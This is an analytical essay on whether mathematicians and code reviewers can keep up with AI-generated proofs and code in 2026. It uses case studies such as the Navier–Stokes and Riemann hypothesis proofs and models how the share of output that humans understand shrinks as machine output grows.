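The cost per agent was modest. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent. OpenAI used an internal model more capable than Astra, and its real cost is unknown.

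The source of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleges, Scientific American reports, that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, which then used its model to finish the work. OpenAI says it had heard only that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve a version of the Euler problem with an external force, whereas its own agents solved the version without one.

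If the agents did benefit from someone else's method, the run is weaker evidence of what copies can discover on their own. The dispute doesn't affect the Lean check, which certifies the argument whatever its origin. The number of agents and the details of the search come from OpenAI's own account. The figure of 10,000 agents in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also comes from the company's announcement.

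Even if the account is accurate, it gives no value for g. OpenAI does not report how 100 or 1,000 agents would have done on the same problem with the same help. The run shows that a very large group can succeed at joint work, but not that the problem required 10,000 agents or that the run used them efficiently.

### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

Anthropic runs even more agents, but probably not as one team. It said that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. This is also a company claim, and it doesn't measure what the agents produced. If the agents worked on thousands of separate tasks, most would have had no reason to communicate, like the developers of unrelated software libraries.

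Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, completing most of a task under human supervision. It says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part the company measured. But people can follow only a tiny part of what the agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 200 million a week. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

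Those 50 cases measure how much people inspect for safety rather than how much they understand, but they show how a company can add agents faster than it adds human readers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

### Results that machines can leave apart

Agents seem to face coordination costs, as people do. They spend effort on messages and lose information in passing it on, and in several experiments they did worse together than alone. Their advantage over people is that a developer can often avoid joint work, either by giving each copy a different problem or by replacing the model with a stronger one that can do the work alone.

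People can divide separate results too. If a thousand copies settle a thousand unrelated questions, a thousand specialists can each study one answer, with hardly any links between them. This becomes difficult when people want to know what the answers mean together. Suppose each copy works out how a different substance affects the liver. The copies can finish without communicating, but a doctor whose patient takes several of these substances needs to know how they interact. A thousand substances form 499,500 pairs. Doubling the number of copies and substances doubles the number of results but raises the number of pairs to almost two million. Most pairs may not matter, but somebody has to find out which ones do.

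A thousand unconnected results still count as output, but a group understands them as a whole only if its members can explain how they relate. Better coordination between agents would not remove this difference. It would let machines produce more results like the Navier–Stokes proof, whose steps depend on one another, so people cannot divide such a proof among themselves as easily as a thousand separate answers.

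## How much expert effort machine-made results have needed

In 2026, AI companies gave mathematicians hundreds of separate answers and some single proofs too long for anyone to read. Nobody recorded the hours spent explaining these results, but public records show roughly how many people worked on explaining some of them and how far they got.

### Nine authors for one short proof

In May, a model at OpenAI answered Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A well-chosen square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found a family of arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. For large enough n, this exceeds the conjectured limit.

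In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) rewrote the proof in about five pages. The model had used many prime numbers, but Will Sawin noticed after reading its argument that one is enough. In the new version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value disproves the conjecture. All this took at most six weeks, since Thomas Bloom still listed the problem as open on 16 April.

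The five-page proof needed more than one kind of specialist. The paper has nine authors, but they did not all check the proof. OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct, though he says the problem itself lies far from his expertise. Timothy Gowers says he lacks the number theory to assess the proof in detail. Noga Alon knows the history of the problem and could say why the answer matters to geometers.

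Gowers also suggests a way to think about why this result was easy to explain, even if it was hard to find. He informally measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, which few people had seriously tried because almost everyone believed Erdős. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature.

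The same seems to be true of a result from July, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomial equations. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result. The Greek news site ot.gr, relaying a Guardian report, quotes Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney as saying that the community quickly understood the counterexample and learned from it that people had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later, AI made major progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how it had done so.

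### Hundreds of answers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so few of the results are likely to be as easy to absorb as the Jacobian counterexample.

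OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results in Lean, or 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after it withdrew three, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower share, 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. The first figure counts manuscripts and the second counts problems, each of which can have several manuscripts.

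The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and OpenAI had repaired 14 others by 10 October. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs. Seventeen faulty papers out of 722 is a low rate, but the true rate may be higher because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

Mathematicians who tried to read the papers often struggled. Brendan Hassett of Brown University, one of more than three dozen mathematicians The Verge spoke to, said the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Henry Wilton, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026),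 had only glanced at the papers but thought they "vary wildly in quality". These are first impressions from the first few days, but they come from editors and specialists, the people who would have to explain the papers.

### What a certificate leaves for people to do

As in the Equational Theories Project, someone must still confirm that each formal statement means what its author intended, though this can be quick. The most celebrated result in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues note that the result's formal statement has only nine lines, while the paper has 199 pages. A number theorist can check in an afternoon whether the nine lines express the intended result, but may then need months to learn why it is true.

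A paper and its Lean version may also contain different proofs. OpenAI published a Lean version alongside its Navier–Stokes paper, which came from a run with about 10,000 agents. On 6 October Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team published a study showing that the two do not match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

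This matters more for understanding the result than for whether it is true. Mathematicians had spent a month trying to follow the paper, assuming that Lean had certified its argument. If Hansen is right, Lean certified a different argument, so a reader who finds a gap in the paper can't assume that the certified proof fills it. Comparing a paper with its code requires someone who can read both, and few people in most fields can.

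### How many readers 372 problems need

If every problem received nine readers, as the unit-distance proof did, the 372 problems in the October release would need 3,348 reading assignments. That is probably an overestimate, since most of the nine were commenting on the result instead of checking it. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians examine an earlier result of Claude's about the zeta function, while another employee worked with Claude to formalise it. With two readers per problem, the October release would need 744 assignments.

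No one has measured how long an assignment takes. Wilton named three problems he cares about, mentioned "at least ten others", and expected the proofs of all of them to take months to check and digest. If thirteen problems took six months, each would take two weeks. The table also includes a slower case, in which each reader needs a quarter of a year, and is based on 46 working weeks a year.

| Readers per problem | Assignments | Working years at two weeks each | Working years at a quarter of a year each |
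|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 744 | 32 | 186 |
| 9 | 3,348 | 146 | 837 |

The world has enough mathematicians to cover all 3,348 assignments. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-eight Fields Medal winners published an open letter warning that the AI companies' approach could produce solutions without understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by the October release, and half of them would be enough if each took one assignment.

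A group theorist can't take over an assignment in number theory. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, looked at the group theory section and found that it contained almost all the major open problems in his field. Suppose a field has 13 of the problems and 30 people who can read them. With nine readers per problem and two weeks per assignment, each person would get about four assignments, or two months of full-time reading. A field could manage this once, but it would be much harder if a similar release came every few months, since these people also teach and do their own research.

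Some of the problems are also connected. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this 62-page proof depends on two other new papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed either one. Four papers cite the result on the zeta function. Roman Sauer considers problems 207 and 335 as far apart as two problems could be, but he noticed that their solutions share a trick because he had used it in his own work. Readers who each study one problem would miss that connection unless they discussed their work with each other, and 372 problems form 69,006 pairs.

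### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes lie on a single line. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments to guide a reader.

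Confirming that the proof is correct took very little human time. The next day, after members of the Lean community had run checks, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" in it. People read the definitions in the final statement, and programs checked the rest. By 22 November, Lean's own checker and four independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Some of the longest runs had not finished by then, but no check had rejected it.

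Alpöge writes that he has not mastered large parts of the proof himself. In his note, he traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which was used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields, and lists ingredients from many branches of number theory. Specialists therefore have very little explanation between a sentence or two about the main idea and a machine-checked list of steps. The length of 250,000 pages given in many news reports is not a measurement. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge has apologised for the figure, which he meant as a joke.

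Suppose a hundred people divided the 819,000 theorems and lemmas among themselves and spent ten minutes on each. This would take about 76 years of full-time work in total, so the group could finish in nine months. Each person would have read about 8,190 statements, and none of them would know why the proof works. Adding readers would shorten the nine months but give each person a smaller piece to connect with everyone else's.

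Shortening the proof would help much more than adding readers. Datta (2026) reported in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* on 29 November that one team had compressed the code to some 76,000 lines and found it correct. This is a single newspaper report and needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the team made the proof about 220 times shorter in nine days. At a returns exponent of 0.7, a group would need about 2,300 times as many readers to read the original 220 times faster.

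For comparison, *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two Lean versions of the unit-distance proof, written by different systems. One has 14,831 lines and the other roughly 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier theorems without proof. The compressed Riemann proof would be two to five times as long as these. But line counts are a crude guide to reading effort, since two versions of the same proof can differ this much in length. A shorter program can also be harder to read if it packs more into each line.

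By December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof. Alpöge plans to write it up properly and give talks, and he expects the argument to become massively simpler. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, expects that understanding the proof will take time. Proofs written without AI can also be slow to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft of one such proof for months before Alpöge's announcement, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through it afterwards.

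### Organising the readers

Some of the work could move from readers to the companies. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians that formed after the Navier–Stokes announcement, asked the community what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, recommends that before a company releases a proof that nobody understands yet, it should:

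- search the literature for related ideas and cite them;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper;
- formalise the proof as far as possible;
- document how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve.

AGMAI also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding, but through independent nonprofits, so that mathematicians decide what to study.

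These steps reduce the hours each reader needs, however many readers there are. If a cleaner write-up saved two days on each of 3,348 assignments, it would save about 29 working years in total, and the company would have to prepare it only once. OpenAI followed some of the advice a week later. It disclosed the number of problems and the typical computing time, and promised to fund conferences on the results. But it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and did not list the problems its model had failed to solve.

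Companies can also hold a proof back until someone has read it. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. This protects everyone else from reading a faulty proof, but it also limits the possible readers to five. Critics objected to the secrecy at a Royal Society meeting three days after the announcement.

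Readers also need a reason to take part. Mathematicians have traditionally built careers on proving things first, so a young researcher who spends a year explaining a machine's proof may have little to show a hiring committee. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss this and other problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also calls for large-scale collaborations with shared resources, new ways to organise knowledge and track progress, and credit for everyone who takes part. It suggests naming each person's role, as laboratory scientists do. Where roles are not clear, it recommends that the authors collectively understand the paper in detail, even if a computer has checked the proof.

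Jon Keating of Oxford, who convened the Royal Society meeting with Ben Green, wonders whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to understand their results. The comparison suits the Riemann proof better than the October release, most of which small groups could study separately. But particle physicists know how their detector divides into parts because they designed it, whereas nobody has shown that the Riemann archive's 14 parts correspond to stages of the argument that a team could study alone. A few people would first have to work out how to divide the argument, and the compressed version, if it holds up, would be a sensible place to start.

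Some mathematicians would rather not do this work. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI, and Terence Tao shared the group's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. A boycott could reduce the number of specialists who attend the conferences that OpenAI has promised to fund, though it need not stop anyone from reading the company's papers.

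The account in ot.gr puts the number of experts now trying to explain the Riemann proof at hundreds or thousands, a range too wide to plan with, and does not describe how they have divided the work. Volunteers organised the checking within two days, using a public page and a shared repository. This was easy because each volunteer could run a program and report whether it had accepted the proof. A volunteer who understands one lemma, however, has no comparable result to report until others understand the lemmas around it.

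### When a company could not add enough reviewers

Software companies have faced a similar problem for longer, and their records are better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

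Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

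People did more careful review than before, even though its share of pull requests fell. For every 100 pull requests the company used to have each month, it now has 310. Those with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, an increase of two thirds, which is slightly more than the increase in reviewers. Those that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Careful review grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, as one would expect of separable work, but the amount of code grew much faster.

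He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs after an AI-written change than to add new features. These measures would miss gradual harm, such as code becoming harder to maintain because fewer people know how it works. The company is an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Its experience shows that a group can ship twice as much per person while people look closely at a smaller share of it, but not whether they understand the product as well as before.

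A second data set suggests that this is not limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the typical rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. The drop is clearer among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, before such tools were in use, about 50% of their pull requests were reviewed, already a lower share than for other contributors. That share later fell below 30%.

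Using AI to review code has not removed the problem of keeping up with the volume of changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Those who did so did not report less difficulty with the volume, and interviews suggest that the volume was why they had turned to AI. When an AI reviewer comments on a pull request, 89% of developers check whether the comment is valid, which adds to their reading.

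## Comparing the growth of understanding with the growth of output

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, 21% of proposed code changes still received a written human comment after output had tripled. If careful review had grown in proportion to the number of reviewers, the share would have been about 19%. A similar calculation for research needs only a few inputs and shows when coordination costs matter.

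Suppose that N specialists understand a × N^g results a year, where g is the returns exponent and a is the number of results that one specialist working alone would understand. If machines produce Y results a year, the share that people understand is

s = a × N^g / Y

If this comes to more than 1, the specialists understand everything and have time to spare. To follow how the share changes, it helps to take the natural logarithm of each yearly growth factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Doubling in a year becomes a rate of 0.693, and growth of 4% becomes 0.039. Then

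growth of s = g × growth of N + growth of a − growth of Y

The share holds steady or rises if the first two terms add up to at least the third.

### If output doubles every year

Suppose that output doubles every year, the number of specialists grows by 4% a year, and a stays the same. At g = 1, the share falls at a rate of 0.693 − 0.039, or 0.654, so it halves every 12.7 months. At g = 0.8, the top of the range that evidence from software teams suggests for large groups, it halves every 12.6 months. Coordination costs shorten the halving time by only about five days because the exponent affects only the contribution from headcount growth, which is small at 4% a year. Even if the added specialists contributed nothing, the share would take 12 months to halve.

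The exponent g matters much more to anyone who tries to keep up by hiring. The number of specialists would have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/g) every year, or by 100% at g = 1, 138% at g = 0.8 and 300% at g = 0.5. Training time makes this even less realistic. At g = 1, if training takes five years, people who start this year would qualify when the workforce is already 32 times its present size and has to double again, so 32 trainees would have to start this year for every specialist now working. At g = 0.8, about 105 would have to start.

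A single large expansion lets understanding keep up with output for a while. At g = 1, ten times as many specialists understand ten times as much, which matches 3.3 doublings of output. At g = 0.8, they understand 6.3 times as much, which matches 2.7 doublings, so coordination costs shorten the time gained by about eight months. Some of the extra specialists could be researchers whose previous work machines now do, but a funder can reassign the same people only once.

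### How fast researchers and machine output are growing

The number of researchers worldwide grew by an average of 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), so 4% is a realistic round figure. The trend is similar in the average OECD country, where researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of total employment between 2015 and 2024, or about 3.6% a year before counting any growth in employment (OECD, 2026). The OECD counts managers and engineers who oversee research and development as researchers, so the number of people who can judge new work in a particular subject may be growing at a quite different rate.

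The number of researchers could not double every year for long. According to the UN figures, there were 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023. With annual doubling, everyone on Earth would be a researcher in a little over nine years.

The figure for machine output is much less reliable. There seems to be no yearly count of machine-made results, and the nearest substitute is the number of tokens AI systems process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that this number has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Epoch calls its measures of demand imperfect, and many of the tokens go to uses like search summaries instead of research.

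Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of results. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion, at least 6,500 times as many. The choice of measure matters even for AI production as a whole. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000%.

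The table shows how long the understood share takes to halve if specialists grow by 4% a year and a stays the same.

| Growth of output | g = 1 | g = 0.8 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Never | 88 years | 35 years |
| 10% a year | 12.4 years | 10.8 years | 9.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 12.7 months | 12.6 months | 12.3 months |
| 3.4 times every year | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 6.9 months |
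| 10 times every year | 3.7 months | 3.7 months | 3.6 months |

The output growth figure is weak, so how fast people fall behind is uncertain, but they fall behind if output grows faster than about 4% a year. Coordination costs have a large effect only in the top two rows, where output doesn't grow much faster than the workforce.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites research linking the use of language models to 36% more preprints a month on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. If AI raised total output once by 36% to 60% and output then stayed level, a workforce growing by 4% a year would catch up in 8 to 12 years at g = 1 and 10 to 15 years at g = 0.8. These times are only a rough guide, because the studies did not measure autonomous agents or whether the results were correct.

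*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that no community of human reviewers could evaluate ten times the current volume of publications. If the workforce grew by 4% a year, it would take 59 years to become large enough to handle that volume at g = 1, and 73 years at g = 0.8.

### When the output is one connected whole

These calculations assume that specialists can form as many groups as they like. A thousand separate results can go to two hundred teams of five, and a funder can cover twice as many results by paying for twice as many teams, which keeps g close to 1. This doesn't work for a single proof whose steps all depend on one another, because a team that studies only one part won't learn why the whole proof works.

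If everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else and each link takes 1% of the week, a group's output peaks at about 50 people, who do the work of about 25. Growing from 10 people to 50 multiplies output by 2.8, or about 1.5 doublings. Growing from 50 to 500 gains nothing. If their results can stay separate, the same 500 people could work as ten groups of 50 and produce ten times as much as one group, or 3.3 doublings.

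For example, reading the theorems and lemmas in the Riemann archive would take about 76 working years. If the readers also had to connect every part with every other, the best possible team would need about three years, and hiring more people would only slow it down. A proof twice as long would take six years. Such a team can work at a rate of at most about a/(4c), where a is the speed at which each person works and c is the share of the week each link takes. To understand a proof twice as long in the same time, the team would therefore have to halve the time each link takes or double each person's speed.

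*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which proposes a framework for research with AI, also warns that checking AI output can take more expertise and attention than people have, particularly when the output is large or its parts depend on each other. It doesn't estimate how large or interdependent the output has to be before this happens.

Most proofs are probably less connected than this. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), automated proof-checkers let people break a problem into small chunks, solve them one at a time and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. A reader can do something similar by accepting a lemma that Lean has certified and studying only its statement and how the rest of the argument uses it. If each part of a proof bears on only about ten others, the peak disappears and adding readers helps again.

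A program can count how many other lemmas each lemma in a Lean proof uses, so a planner can get a first idea of how connected the proof is before hiring anyone. But the count may miss other connections, such as two lemmas that use the same trick.

### What would have to change each year

People might keep up if they need to understand less of the output than the comparison assumes, or if each specialist becomes faster. The table shows how much each input would have to change per year to hold the share steady if, each year, output doubles and the number of specialists grows by 4%. The figures are for g = 1 and are almost the same for g = 0.8.

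| Objection | Input it changes | Change needed every year |
|---|---|---|
| Most results need no human reader | Y, which counts only results worth understanding | The proportion worth understanding falls by 48% |
| Results overlap and compress | Y, which counts distinct ideas instead of results | Twice as many results contain only 4% more ideas |
| Better tools help people understand faster | a | Each specialist understands 92% more |

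### Ignoring most of the output

If only 1% of results are worth reading, and picking them out takes no time, the same specialists can keep up with 100 times as many results. That increase is 6.6 doublings of output, or about seven years of growth. After that, people fall behind again unless the proportion worth reading keeps shrinking. To keep up for another ten years, it would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 70,000.

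That is possible if machines mostly add results that nobody has a use for. Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0* that solving problems was only a proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics, and that it no longer matches those goals now that proofs are abundant. The number of results worth understanding could therefore grow much more slowly than the total number of results.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people can't just use answers and leave out the explanations, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. He appeals to thousands of years of intellectual history rather than to measurements, and there are exceptions, such as a drug that works although nobody knows how. But his argument doesn't require people to understand every result, only enough to tell which ones matter.

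Choosing which results to understand takes expert time. Suppose a specialist needs one hour to decide whether a result is worth understanding and 80 hours to understand it. If 1% of results are worth understanding, each result takes 1.8 hours on average, so specialists can handle about 44 times as many results as they could if they had to understand every one. If choosing took no time, they could handle 100 times as many. Even if no results were worth understanding, specialists could sort only 80 times as many.

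*AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) describes peer review as this kind of sorting, in which a few qualified readers look at a claim before everyone else spends time on it. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that when reviewer capacity is fixed and researchers submit k times as many manuscripts, the time available to check each one falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. Manuscripts are also harder to sort at a glance when they take less work to produce. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) uses an economic model of journals to show that weaker researchers can then imitate stronger ones more easily.

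Journals could rely more on who wrote a paper, for example by requiring an established researcher to vouch for a newcomer. But *The Generative AI Gold Rush* warns that such endorsements create barriers for independent scholars and people from new fields, who may be the ones to connect the journal's field with other subjects.

An AI system could do the sorting instead. *The Industrialization of Research* objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to evaluate the AI reviewers. Specialists could check a random sample of the results the system rejects, but this would work better for results that matter by themselves than for those that matter only in combination. For example, the chemist's note about sunlight would look unimportant to anyone who hadn't heard from the nurse. So the people who decide what to ignore have to know what other specialists are working on, which brings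 back some of the coordination costs that ignoring results was supposed to avoid.

### Overlap and compression

Two of the results from late 2026 overlap. According to Leech and colleagues, one of the October proofs shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved six weeks later, implies the same thing, so a reader who understands the second proof doesn't need the 199 pages of the first to know why this is true. The October paper is still useful for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family that the Riemann hypothesis itself doesn't cover.

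Ordinary research also shows signs of overlap. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that researchers who do AI-augmented work publish 3.02 times as many papers, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. If more papers cover a narrower range of topics, each may add less that is new. AI adoption also reduces engagement between scientists by 22%, which could make them less likely to notice when their results overlap.

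Suppose the number of distinct ideas grows only as the square root of the number of results, so that four times as many results contain twice as many ideas. The share of ideas that people understand would still halve about every 27 months.

Compression can produce much larger gains for a single result. One team reportedly shortened the Riemann code by a factor of about 220. If the effort of understanding it fell by the same factor, the saving would offset 7.8 doublings of output, though the real saving is probably smaller. To offset output that doubles every year, each year's results would have to compress almost twice as well as the previous year's.

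### Faster specialists

For better tools to close the gap, a result that takes 80 hours to understand today would have to take about seven minutes ten years from now. Some gains so far are large. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would previously have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If "weeks" means three five-day weeks, he worked 15 times as fast, which would equal 3.9 doublings if it applied to all his work.

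It probably doesn't. If half of a specialist's time goes into routine work and a tool eliminates that work, a doubles once and then stops growing, because the other half takes as long as before. Tao says in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* that AI gives him more graphics, code and literature research, but that he still does the core of his work with pen and paper. He thinks that without those additions he wouldn't finish a paper much faster than in the past. These are the impressions of two people, and tools that sped up the core of the work would have a much larger effect.

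Part of any time saved goes into checking. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who save time with AI said they spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. People may also overestimate how much they have understood. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites Messeri and Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", which arise when AI removes the difficulties that would have revealed gaps in a researcher's knowledge. A planner who wants to measure a should therefore test what readers have understood instead of timing their reading.

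Several smaller changes could also combine. If ideas grow only as the square root of results, better tools would need to raise a by 36% a year instead of 92%. Coordination costs at g = 0.8 would bring the required increase to 37%.
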